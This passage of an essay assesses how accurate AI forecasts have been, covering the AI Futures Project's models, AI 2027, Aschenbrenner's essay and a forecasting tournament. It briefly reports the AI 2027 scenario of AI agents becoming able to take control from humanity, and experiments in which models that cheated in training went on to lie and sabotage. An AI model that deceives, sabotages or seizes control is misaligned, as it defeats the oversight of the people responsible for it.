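The accelerating curve reaches infinity after 50 months. It is also insensitive to the data. If today's horizon were 3.6 seconds instead of an hour, the date when the constant trend reaches one year of work would be delayed by 50 months, but the accelerating curve's date by only 10 months.

In 2025 the blogger titotal criticised the model, arguing that the choice of curve largely decided the predicted date and had little evidence behind it. The project agreed that a graph it had publicised did not represent the model's typical path. It also dropped one of its arguments for acceleration, admitted that its forecasts for another benchmark didn't fit its time-horizon forecasts, and awarded titotal $500 for finding the mistakes. But it kept the accelerating curve, reasoning that if AI will one day beat humans at tasks of every length, the measured horizon must at some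 point become infinite.

That argument supports acceleration eventually, but we can't tell from it when acceleration starts or how strong it is, and the forecast needs both. In the April model, with Lifland's median inputs, the accelerating curve gave January 2027 for a superhuman coder and the constant doubling time gave September 2028. In the December model, with Kokotajlo's inputs, replacing the accelerating curve with a constant doubling time moved the automated coder from 2029 to 2034. A constant doubling time of about four months, the recent pace, gave 2030. In that model, assuming acceleration therefore moved the forecast by about five years compared with the long-run trend, but only about one year compared with the recent pace.

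### From 2027 to the 2030s and back

The December 2025 update moved the central date for a superhuman coder about five years later, from January 2027 to December 2031, again with Lifland's median inputs. Little of the change came from new evidence. About two years came from a smaller boost from AI before full automation, partly because the old model had a programming error and partly because it left out the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. About one year each came from slower growth in computing power and staff, the need for chips to run experiments, and revised estimates, mostly for time horizons.

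Within four months, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. He had cut his estimates of the horizon's doubling time, from 5.5 months to 4, and of the horizon an automated coder needs, from three years to one. On a constant trend, the first change brings the date forward by 15 months over ten doublings. The second removes log₂ 3, or about 1.6, doublings, which would take about six months at the new rate. Measurements prompted the first change, but Kokotajlo made the second because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him.

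In August 2026 the project switched to an input it trusted more, coding uplift, which is how many times faster programmers work with AI than without it. The simplest version assumes that uplift minus one doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 at the time, that the doubling time was five months, and that an automated coder required an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one must then grow from 1 to 19, which is 4.2 doublings and takes 21 months. But a METR study had found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, probably an underestimate, and Anthropic's own employees reported about 4. Starting from 1.2 gives 33 months, and starting from 4 gives 13. The method's most important measurement therefore still depends partly on which source one believes.

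In November, METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took this to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which matches 2 raised to the power 0.8. Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the most aggressive of the set, their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up this large by November 2026.

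They then kept only the simulated runs that showed a speed-up of 1.7. The median date at which those runs reached a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. They also tried several simpler extrapolations, which gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. They all now expect the milestone in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows AI down. Kokotajlo's median for the same milestone was 2031 in December 2025 and the end of 2028 in August 2026.

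In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) goes further than her 2020 model. She writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

These dates depend heavily on one METR estimate. Lorica reports that it ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. With 1.4 in place of 2, the same calculation gives an AI-driven speed-up of 1.3 instead of 1.7. Filtering the runs also has a weakness: a model that gave an observed event less than a 4% chance may be wrong, and then its few matching runs are a poor guide to what comes next. Lifland and colleagues looked for the flaw and reached no firm conclusion. When they also kept only runs with a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the dates moved later, because growth from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months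 is slower than in most of the runs they had kept before.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects to a different link. Lifland and colleagues give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will match top experts at nearly every mental task before 2028. Tadepalli replies that METR's evidence concerns only AI research, while people who expect a long wait usually place the bottleneck later, for instance in collecting data from other fields. Tadepalli's point about the evidence seems right to me, although it doesn't show that the bottleneck exists.

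### When modellers correct their own model

The project's published forecasts are usually not the model's output. Each author starts from that output and changes it to allow for things the model leaves out, and they call the result an "all-things-considered" forecast. These are the medians in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*:

| Forecaster and date | Milestone | Model's median | Forecaster's own median |
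|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, April 2025 | Superhuman coder | December 2028 | 2030 |
| Lifland, December 2025 | Automated coder | late 2030 | mid-2032 |
| Kokotajlo, December 2025 | Automated coder | 2029 | 2030 |
| Kokotajlo, December 2025 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2030 | 2031 |

Companies that forecast sales each month also combine a program's forecast with judgment, as a planner adjusts it to allow for, say, a promotion or a lost customer. In *Effective Forecasting and Judgmental Adjustments* (2009), Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues compared more than 60,000 such forecasts from four companies with actual sales. On average, the adjustments improved accuracy at three of the four companies. Large adjustments tended to help, while small ones often reduced accuracy. Lowering a forecast helped much more often than raising it, which suggests that planners were too optimistic about sales.

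A likely reason for the difference in size is that planners make large changes when they have specific news, like Meehl's broken leg, and small ones when they are tinkering. By that standard, the changes in the table look weakly justified. Lifland's main reasons were unknown mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data, and Kokotajlo wanted to err on the side of caution. Kokotajlo had some private information, but it pointed towards earlier dates. All four changes moved the date later, and by November 2026 the same people thought even the unadjusted dates had been too late.

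None of the milestones has arrived, so nobody can score these changes yet. In December 2025 Lifland justified another delay partly by the success of the first, since 2030 now looked like a better forecast than December 2028. But he was judging the first delay by a newer version of the model, not by anything that had happened. If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, both delays will have been mistakes.

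Kokotajlo's case also counts against always deferring to the model. In December 2025 Kokotajlo felt strongly that an automated coder was less than five years away and that events would roughly follow *AI 2027*, but a year or two later. Kokotajlo decided this intuition was probably wrong and mostly went with the model's later dates, but the evidence since then suggests the intuition was closer.

Cotra's forecast for 2026 is easier to check. In January, the long-run trend implied that the best time horizon would be a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra raised this to 24 hours because recent growth might be faster than the long-run trend. Seven weeks later, after Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, she judged her forecasts much too conservative, so her adjustment was in the right direction but too small.

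### How much the worst input matters

When a model multiplies several inputs together, the least accurate one can account for most of the error in the result. Suppose three inputs are each typically wrong by a factor of 2 and a fourth by a factor of 10, and the errors are independent. The squares of the errors add on a log scale, so the result is typically wrong by a factor of about 13. Even if years of work made the first three inputs perfect, the result would still typically be wrong by a factor of 10. Adding detail to a model therefore helps little unless it improves the weakest input, and the modeller may not know which one that is. Cotra knew which input she had studied least, but her model's stated uncertainty didn't reflect this.

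When forecasters write their inputs down, other people can find the mistakes. Crox could trace most of Cotra's error to one growth rate, and Kokotajlo and his co-authors could break a five-year change down by cause. Correcting a model doesn't always make its forecast more accurate, though. The December 2025 model fixed faults in the April version, yet its dates now look worse, probably because the old faults had been offsetting an underestimate somewhere else.

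So far there is little sign that structural models beat a plain trend over a year or two. In December 2025 Kokotajlo thought a slowdown in the next year or two was more likely than not, arguing that companies had been rapidly expanding reinforcement learning and could not keep that up once it took most of their computing power. Horizons kept growing at the fast rate, so extending the recent trend would have given a better forecast. But a plain trend has no term for AI doing AI research. The structural models included that possibility years before METR measured it, though they were badly wrong about its timing.

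## How accurate have written scenarios and expert narratives been?

*AI 2027* took its dates from the AI Futures Project's model, but most readers know it as a story. In the story, companies build ever better AI agents through 2025 and 2026, the agents take over AI research in 2027, and they become able to take control from humanity. Kokotajlo, the lead author, published a similar story, "What 2026 Looks Like", in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. It describes how AI might develop in each year from 2022 to 2026. Enough time has passed to check nearly all of the 2021 story and the opening part of *AI 2027*.

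### Ten likely steps make an unlikely story

Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, interviewed Kokotajlo about his method and its results. Kokotajlo writes down his best guess at the next year, then treats that year as if it had happened and writes his best guess at the year after it, and so on.

A detailed scenario is rarely likely as a whole, even if each step is likely given the ones before it. If a story has ten steps and each has an 80% chance of happening regardless of the others, the chance that all ten happen is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. With twenty steps it is about 1%. Each added detail lowers the probability further, even if it makes the story more convincing. But a story that is almost certainly wrong as a whole can still be mostly right. In the ten-step example, about eight steps would happen on average, so it makes more sense to grade the steps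 than to ask whether the whole scenario came true.

A story that follows the most likely event at every step also tends to place events too early. Suppose each of ten steps has an 80% chance of happening on time and a 20% chance of taking six months longer than planned. A writer who picks the most likely outcome each time describes a world without delays, but there is a 62% chance of at least two delays, which would put the ending a year or more behind the story. (The bias is smaller if steps can also come early.) *AI 2027* had superhuman coders arriving in March 2027, while the median forecast of Lifland, one of its writers, was 2030 at the time. Superhuman coders could therefore arrive later than in the story and still earlier than Lifland expected.

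Kokotajlo told Collier that a full story is bound to get many things wrong, and that he sees it as a complement to ordinary numerical forecasting. Writing out each step sometimes shows that a future that sounded absurd makes sense, or that one that sounded reasonable doesn't hold together. It also helps people arguing about abstractions such as "fast takeoff" find out whether they actually disagree, and it raises new questions. Kokotajlo didn't wonder what chatbots would say about their own feelings, or how companies would respond, until he reached the later years of his 2021 story. Chatbots have since started talking about their feelings, and companies have started shaping what they say.

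These are good reasons to write scenarios as an aid to thinking, but they don't show that the scenarios' forecasts are accurate.

### The 2021 story, claim by claim

The table follows Kokotajlo's discussion with Collier, with details from an independent evaluation, *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025).

| Claim in the story | What happened |
|---|---|
| Text predictors become chatbots, then write notes to themselves before answering, then work as agents in teams | Correct, and close to the right years |
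| 2023: revenue covers the cost of training within a year or so | Correct |
| 2024: the largest training run uses about 5 × 10²⁵ operations | Close; xAI's Grok-2 used about 3 × 10²⁵ |
| 2024: chatbot hype fades | Wrong |
| 2024: the chip shortage eases as new factories open | Wrong; the shortage got worse and factories ran late |
| 2024: the US and China fight over chip restrictions | Correct, but the US imposed them in 2022 |
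| 2025: agents emerge from training language models on games such as Diplomacy | Agents arrived, but companies trained them on coding, mathematics and web research |
| 2026: AI assistants arrive, and hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots | Correct, though the number of users was too low |
| 2024 to 2026: AI propaganda and censorship surge | Mostly wrong |
| By 2026: political and religious groups have separate internets | Wrong |

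The independent evaluator extracted 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024 and marked 19 as fully correct, 9 as partly correct or ambiguous and 7 as wrong. The fully correct share fell from 7 of 9 for 2022 to 5 of 10 for 2023 and 7 of 16 for 2024, as one would expect when each year's predictions build on guesses about the year before. The evaluator also noticed that specific technical claims were more accurate than claims about society, and that the story tended to underestimate what AI could do.

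Kokotajlo could not fully explain the miss on propaganda. He used to say mainly that governments and parties were slower to misuse the technology than he had feared, but he now doubts this. He also told Collier that he may have extrapolated a political trend. In 2021 large technology companies seemed to be moderating content in ways that favoured the left, so he expected them to do it with AI, and conservatives to build their own networks in response. Instead the companies mostly stopped, and some of them changed sides. He has not quite given up the prediction, because bot farms don't publish their results and the effect might be larger than anyone can see. That is possible, but a forecast can't be counted as correct if nobody can observe it coming true.

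### How the authors graded *AI 2027*

A scenario with many dated numbers can be graded more finely than right or wrong. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project, February 2026) estimated how fast events were moving compared with the scenario, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. For example, the scenario has the leading company's valuation rising from $300 billion in April 2025 to $500 billion in June. OpenAI reached $500 billion in October, so a rise predicted to take under three months took about six, which the project scored at 0.44.

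| Measure | In the story | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| 80% time horizon on coding tasks | a central run of the project's model | 1.04 times that pace |
| How much AI speeds up AI research | a steady rise | 0.17 times that pace |

Averaged by category, the pace was between 58% and 66%, which the project rounded to 65%. Across the 15 individual predictions, the mean was 75% and the median was 84%. The project averaged by category so that computing power, which accounted for seven of the 15 predictions and was mostly on schedule, would not dominate. The choice of method changed the result by up to about 20 points, and the project chose the less flattering method.

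The time-horizon figure also depends on the comparison. The pace was 0.66 instead of 1.04 when measured against a graph that the project had published with an error.

Kokotajlo and Lifland explained the very low figure for research speed-up in comments on the blog Second Thoughts. They had lowered their estimate of the starting point, but had been roughly right about the rate of increase. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they had thought AI was making research 1.3 times as fast in April 2025 and expected it to reach 1.6, but later decided that it had gone from 1.05 to 1.35. The rise is as large as expected, but measured from the original starting point of 1.3, only a sixth of the expected progress has happened.

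In August 2026 the AI Futures Project graded the story again and found that events were moving at 70% to 90% of its predicted pace. Kokotajlo used about 75% as his working figure. The project calculated that an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027 at a 75% pace and in early 2028 at 60%. Part of the increase since the previous grading may come from dropping the predictions about mid-2025 benchmarks, where the story was far too fast. But the project also dropped the predictions about computing power in late 2025, which mostly held, so the net effect is hard to guess. Revenue was well ahead of the story by then. According to Todd, *AI 2027* had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, and Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

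The project's worst numerical miss was on public concern about AI, which it measured with one opinion survey that showed no increase. The authors wondered whether they should have chosen a different survey question. They may be right, but forecasters who choose a new measure after seeing the result can excuse almost any miss. They also conceded that the section on mid-2026 was mostly wrong. In that section, China's government merges the country's AI projects and makes getting computing power for them a high priority, but there was no sign that this had happened.

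### Checks by outsiders

The scenario's writers assigned all these grades themselves. They published their calculations and arguably graded their research speed-up forecast too harshly, but it still matters whether outsiders agree.

*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) found that the story's predictions for August 2025 had essentially come true by the end of September, about a month late. This is much more favorable than the project's own assessment of the same year, and the review notes that these predictions were the easiest to verify. *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026), which follows 53 predictions, reported in April 2026 that 27 were confirmed, ahead of schedule or on track, four were behind, 13 were "emerging" and nine could not be tested yet. The success rate is 27 of 31 if the emerging predictions are excluded and 27 of 44 if they count as failures. The tracker's clearest pattern was that dangers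 had appeared earlier than predicted and capabilities later. For example, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of unknown security flaws in software in early 2026, while the story had placed this kind of ability in early 2027.

Outside forecasters at the company FutureSearch studied the AI 2027 project's model before publication, thought the story far-fetched, and forecast that a superhuman coder would arrive in 2032. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) describes an "unnerving" number of parallels with real events a year later, and moves the forecast to 2031. It also acknowledges that a story is hard to score, because nobody can measure how many details were right or how close they came.

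A reader who already knows what happened can usually find a passage in a scenario that resembles it, and one of those parallels is an example. In the story, the leading company sidelines or fires "AI safety sympathizers" in May 2027 because it fears leaks. In February 2026 the US defence secretary labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after it refused to remove some of its safety restrictions, and a federal judge later blocked the decision. FutureSearch counts this as a match in political logic, but the story was about individuals inside a company, and the real dispute was between a company and the government.

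Some claims can't be graded even loosely. A commenter on a forum copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* notes that benchmark scores and revenue are graded strictly, while "the model was aligned" (meaning it reliably does what its makers intend) remains an unverified claim until something goes badly wrong.

### *Situational Awareness*

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had recently left OpenAI, published *Situational Awareness*, an essay arguing that AI able to do the work of an AI researcher was plausible by 2027 and that the US government would take over the leading companies by 2027 or 2028. The technical part extrapolates trends but presents them as a narrative. Aschenbrenner expected growth in training compute and better algorithms each to multiply effective computation by about 3.2 a year. Together they would increase it about tenfold a year, close to the 10.7 times in Epoch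 AI's data.

Two reviews with different methods reach similar verdicts. *How did Leopold do?* (2026) is largely the work of Anthropic's model Claude, which checked Aschenbrenner's main claims against evidence up to March 2026. Investment and algorithms were ahead of his forecast, benchmark scores broadly matched it, and the government's response lagged behind it. He did not foresee that Chinese companies would make advances of their own or that freely available models would stay close to the best ones. The review rated AI revenue as somewhat low, at $60 billion a year against a forecast of $100 billion by mid-2026, but that rating was premature. By July, on Todd's figures, OpenAI and Anthropic had reached $100 billion between them, so the forecast was about right if it referred to the industry and wrong if it referred to one company.

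*Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026) lists several specific successes. Aschenbrenner expected electricity to limit data centres more than chips would, and natural gas to supply them despite the companies' climate pledges. Most impressively, he wrote that models would gain a great deal from spending much more computation on thinking before they answer. Four months later, OpenAI released o1, the first widely known model of this kind. The review notes that his view wasn't yet the consensus even inside the companies, but OpenAI must already have been developing o1 while he worked there, so his job may have helped him make this prediction.

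The review is more critical of his political forecasts. The companies did not merge, Congress did not spend trillions, and export controls on chips loosened when he had expected them to tighten. Some of these were proposals, so the government's failure to adopt them does not make them failed forecasts. His prediction of a government takeover also has until 2028 to come true. His clearest error was on export controls. According to the review, his optimism about safety also looks less justified now, because in later experiments models that learned to cheat in training went on to lie and sabotage.

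### Short forecasts with a fixed list

The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, ends each edition with about ten predictions for the next 12 months, which the team grades in the following edition. The team keeps the original wording and publishes the failures, so readers can see more than the famous successes. Of the 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025 that have been graded, 33 were hits, 13 were partial hits and 23 were misses. The hit rate is 48%, or 57% if a partial hit counts as half.

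It is hard to say whether 48% is good. The team tries to predict unusual events, such as a particular takeover collapsing, and getting half of those right would be a good record. But the predictions don't come with probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score or compare them with a base rate. The team also grades its own predictions and warns readers to be suspicious of the partial hits.

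Many of the wrong predictions were too early. In 2018 the team predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become an explicit part of the US-China trade war. The team marked this prediction wrong in 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of the dispute. Other wrong predictions got the trend right but named the wrong company.

With partial hits counted as half, the predictions from 2018 to 2024 scored 75% on the industry and 63% on research, but 44% on hardware and 38% on both geopolitics and investment. This fits the pattern in the two scenarios and Aschenbrenner's essay, though there were only four predictions each on geopolitics and investment. The six predictions about policy scored 67%, higher than those about research.

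### What company leaders said would happen

Heads of AI companies rarely write full scenarios, but they often give dates for what they expect. The yearly collection *2025 in AI predictions* grades such claims along with those of researchers and commentators, and most claims about 2025 overestimated AI. In 2024 Elon Musk, who runs xAI, said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. The collection rates Musk's claim mostly false and Amodei's false "in the relevant sense". It also warns that people who make striking short-term predictions are more likely to expect rapid progress.

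Todd looked at the last 18 months and reached a more favorable conclusion, that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic and that anyone who assumed their six-month promises would take six to 18 months would have done pretty well. On the scale used to grade *AI 2027*, that is 0.33 to 1 times the predicted pace.

The two judgments are compatible because the collection records whether a prediction came true by its deadline, while Todd considers how late it was. The AI researcher Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, a famous open question in mathematics, during 2025. The collection marks this false. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, about nine months after the deadline. Amodei's claim was also premature, but by late 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading companies. A yes-or-no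 grade doesn't distinguish these late predictions from ones that never come true.

Some predictions did not set their dates too early. Julian Schrittwieser, another AI researcher, expected models to work on their own for full eight-hour days by mid-2026, and METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had passed eight hours by February.

Todd's rule is based on short-range claims and may not hold for longer ones. If a two-year forecast can also take three times as long, it could mean 2028 or 2032, which is little help for planning. Some larger predictions are now reaching their dates. Anthropic said in 2025 that it expected AI matching Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines by late 2026 or early 2027. Musk said that superintelligence would arrive in 2025 or, failing that, in 2026 "for sure", but with less than a month of 2026 left, it has not. Company leaders also have reasons to sound confident,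 since they are raising money on the strength of these forecasts. But they can see unreleased models, which may be why they have beaten better-calibrated forecasters who could not.

### How much the successes prove

People talk about Kokotajlo's "What 2026 Looks Like" because it did well. When many people write scenarios, a few will look prophetic by luck, and those few get interviewed. Nobody seems to have graded the forgotten scenarios of 2021, so we don't know how often such scenarios succeed. Famous forecasts also tend to be remembered as more accurate than they were. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, jokes that Kokotajlo "got it all right" before listing exceptions. The independent evaluator counted 19 of 35 predictions as correct.

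Forecasts about AI also tend to be right or wrong together. If their average correlation is 0.1, the 35 predictions provide only about as much evidence as eight independent ones.

*AI 2027* is a better test because readers singled out Kokotajlo for his first story before anyone knew how the second would turn out. Meehl similarly wanted researchers to check whether a good clinician stays good. Events have moved at about 75% of the story's pace, two-thirds of the way to its superhuman coder. That is a respectable result and hard to put down to luck alone, but it covers the easy part of the forecast. Second Thoughts argues that people who expect an explosion in AI abilities and those who expect a long, complicated process predict much the same things until very general AI exists. Lifland expects some evidence to distinguish the two views sooner, though it will need careful interpretation. Either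 way, the story's success over its first 16 months is weak evidence about its ending.

Vague wording also inflates the record. The evaluator of the 2021 story had to turn "The hype is building" into a prediction before grading it, and graded all 35 predictions in about an hour, mostly by intuition. The story also predicted that no substantially bigger models would appear in 2024. The evaluator listed this among the most impressive predictions, but Collier counted it as wrong because companies did train some bigger models that year. Since two careful readers can give the same sentence opposite grades, the score of 19 out of 35 could easily have been 16 or 22.

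The good scenarios also get much of their accuracy from trend lines. Kokotajlo told Collier that he forecast models with trillions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) by extending trends in Cotra's work. The dates in *AI 2027* came from a model built on time horizons, and Aschenbrenner described his method as believing in straight lines on a graph. An analyst who only extended trend lines could have made many of the same correct forecasts, but could not have produced the order of events in the 2021 story, from chatbots to written reasoning to teams of agents. Kokotajlo got this by asking at each stage what the obvious next use of the technology would be. This was judgmental combination working well, and it addressed what kind of system would come next, which can't be read from benchmark trends.

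### Does the skill carry over to politics?

In *Forecasting alpha is running out* (1 December 2026), Nardo argued that forecasters earned their reputations when the future of AI was mostly a technical matter. They did well by taking straight lines on logarithmic charts seriously when other people found the results absurd. Forecasters cannot extend a chart to answer the questions that matter now, such as how voters will react to job losses, whether the US and China will negotiate, and whether tension over Taiwan will interrupt the supply of chips.

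Nardo also thinks the forecasts are already becoming less precise. "What 2026 Looks Like", which Kokotajlo wrote alone over a weekend workshop, gave one version of events five years ahead. *AI 2027* looked only two years ahead and had a team and months of modelling behind it, yet it gave wide ranges of dates. This is weaker evidence than the track record, because a forecaster who gives a range may be more honest about uncertainty than one who tells a single story. Kokotajlo's 2021 story would also have looked less precise if he had attached probabilities to it.

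The record mostly supports Nardo. The forecasts about propaganda, separate internets, a merger of China's AI companies and tighter export controls were all political or cultural, and all of them failed. Some political forecasts came true, such as the chip restrictions in the 2021 story and the Pentagon's growing involvement with AI companies in *AI 2027*. Some technical forecasts, about factories and chip supply, also failed, so accuracy may depend more on whether something follows a steady trend than on whether it is technical or political. An election or a change of ownership can reverse a political trend, as happened with the trend behind Kokotajlo's forecast about content moderation.

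The AI Futures Project has dealt with the problem by leaving politics out of its forecasts. Since August 2026 it has forecast what will happen if AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. If a government steps in, it won't be possible to score the project's predicted dates.

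## What happened when superforecasters, experts and simple algorithms answered the same questions?

Kokotajlo, Aschenbrenner and the State of AI team each chose what to predict, so nobody can rank their records against each other or against a trend line. A fair comparison needs every method to answer the same questions at the same time. For AI, the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament came closest to this. The Forecasting Research Institute put the same questions to superforecasters and subject experts, and later compared their accuracy with that of a sample of the public and two very simple algorithms.

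### How the tournament worked

Tetlock and Ezra Karger, an economist and the institute's research director, applied for funding in the summer of 2021. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger said that some people were then claiming to have foreseen something like the COVID-19 pandemic, but no one had systematically surveyed what a large group had expected. The team spent about six months on definitions, because people had used "risk from AI" to mean anything from annoyance to human extinction.

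Participants volunteered. *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, an open call on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked readers to apply by 13 May 2022 and to answer some questions about their views on threats to humanity. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good, and many of them worry about AI. Two analysts then used publications and work history to decide who counted as an expert, and a third settled their disagreements.

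The tournament had 169 participants. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* lists 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but a reader's comment below it gives 88 superforecasters for one of the risk forecasts, so the two figures are probably swapped. The experts specialised in different threats, and only about ten worked on nuclear weapons.

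The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts (Clancy 2023, *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*). In the third stage, the organisers combined superforecasters and experts in new teams, which wrote joint explanations of their forecasts. In the fourth, each team read another team's explanations and could revise its own forecasts. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

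For quantities such as a benchmark score, each person gave five figures, which they thought the outcome had a 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% chance of falling below. An analyst can use these to estimate the probability a forecaster gave to any result. For example, someone's 75% figure might be 80 and their 95% figure 90. A score of 85 is halfway between them, so this person gave about a 15% chance to a score of 85 or more.

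The institute promised prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030, to be paid after those dates. That doesn't work for questions about 2100, so it also offered bonuses to people who wrote persuasive explanations and accurately predicted what other participants would say. It hoped that people who understand everyone else's views also have better views themselves, but this is untested over such long periods.

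*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that superforecasters and experts did not materially change each other's views in four months of discussion. Participants who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gave some practical reasons. One had spent about 90 minutes on a single first forecast, often waited more than a week for feedback, and never got to know a team of "mostly anonymous usernames". The lack of movement was disappointing for a tournament about persuasion, but it makes the comparison of methods cleaner because the two groups stayed distinct.

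### Who was most accurate?

Clancy counts 59 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute counts 172, presumably because it treats each date as a separate question. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 had resolved, covering bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the results in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores are spread. The last column of the table converts them into places among 100 participants, assuming scores follow a bell curve.

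| Comparison | Gap in standard deviations | Equivalent places out of 100 (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Most accurate group of participants against the least accurate | 0.18 | 57th against 50th |
| Educated members of the public against the median participant | 1.82 behind | 3rd against 50th |
| Median of all participants' forecasts against an individual's | about 1 ahead | 84th against 50th |

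Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were almost equally accurate. The gap of 0.18 standard deviations was not statistically significant, but the test could easily have missed a real difference. With groups of 80 and 89 people, luck alone would typically produce a gap of √(1/80 + 1/89), or about 0.15. The true gap could therefore be anywhere from zero to about half a standard deviation. The range is wider if the groups were smaller, as a group of specialists in one field must have been.

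The public did poorly partly because they put in less effort. They answered a survey, while participants spent dozens of hours reading and arguing, so it's unclear how much of the gap of 1.82 came from skill or knowledge.

Over four months, 169 superforecasters and experts made forecasts. Individually, they failed to beat either of two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of their forecasts helped far more than choosing between superforecasters and experts. The median did somewhat better than the no-change forecast, though the evidence for this was weak, and there was no sign that it beat the trend.

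### The four AI capability questions

The institute published detailed results for four questions about what AI would be able to do. Three concerned benchmarks:

- **MATH** consists of problems from school mathematics competitions. The system has to produce the answer itself, with no options to choose from.
- **MMLU** is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, from high school level to professional law and medicine. Each question has four options, so guessing scores about 25%.
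- **QuALITY** tests whether a system understands long passages of text. Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* (2022) lists a related question about the "SAT-style score on the hard subset" of QuALITY. Marking of this kind deducts points for wrong answers, so that guessing gains nothing on average.

The fourth question asked when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. Competitors write full proofs for six problems over two days. AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal score in July 2025.

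The table gives the probabilities each group assigned to what happened. For the benchmarks, this is presumably the probability of a score at least as high as the real one, calculated from the five figures.

| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

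On every question, the superforecasters and the experts both expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off each time. The experts gave the actual outcomes two to four times as much probability as the superforecasters did. If the questions are scored as yes-or-no, the superforecasters' average Brier score is 0.82 and the experts' is 0.58, both far worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time.

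The four outcomes, like most in AI, are linked, so the four misses count for less than four independent ones would. If the outcomes had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of 0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023, or about 1 in 32,000, that all four would happen. If they were completely linked, the chance would be that of the least likely one, 2.3%, or about 1 in 43. For the experts, the range is from 1 in 500 to 1 in 12. The true chances are probably closer to the figures for completely linked outcomes. The superforecasters therefore made something like one large mistake about the pace of AI, and the experts made a smaller one. A careful forecaster who covers many unrelated subjects will sometimes make a mistake of that size, so these four results alone can't establish that superforecasters always underestimate the pace of AI.

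### Equal overall, different by subject

The climate questions help to explain why the experts led on AI but nearly tied with the superforecasters over all 38 questions. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

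On all six of these questions, experts expected more change than superforecasters did. This made the experts more accurate on AI, which changed quickly, and less accurate on the climate technologies, which hardly changed. An overall score doesn't show this difference. It also doesn't show how much of the experts' success with AI came from understanding AI and how much from expecting new technology to arrive quickly. People in any field may be optimistic about what they work on.

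Earlier research also found that the value of expertise depends on the subject. *Long range subjective probability* (2016) covers forecasts that specialists and generalists made in 1988 and 1997 for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. It reports that specialists were better at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons but no better at predicting changes to national borders. Accuracy also fell faster over time on the subjects where specialists had no advantage.

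### Why simple algorithms did so well

The institute attributes the algorithms' success partly to the kinds of questions that had resolved. Many were about unlikely events, which did not happen, and others were about quantities that change slowly.

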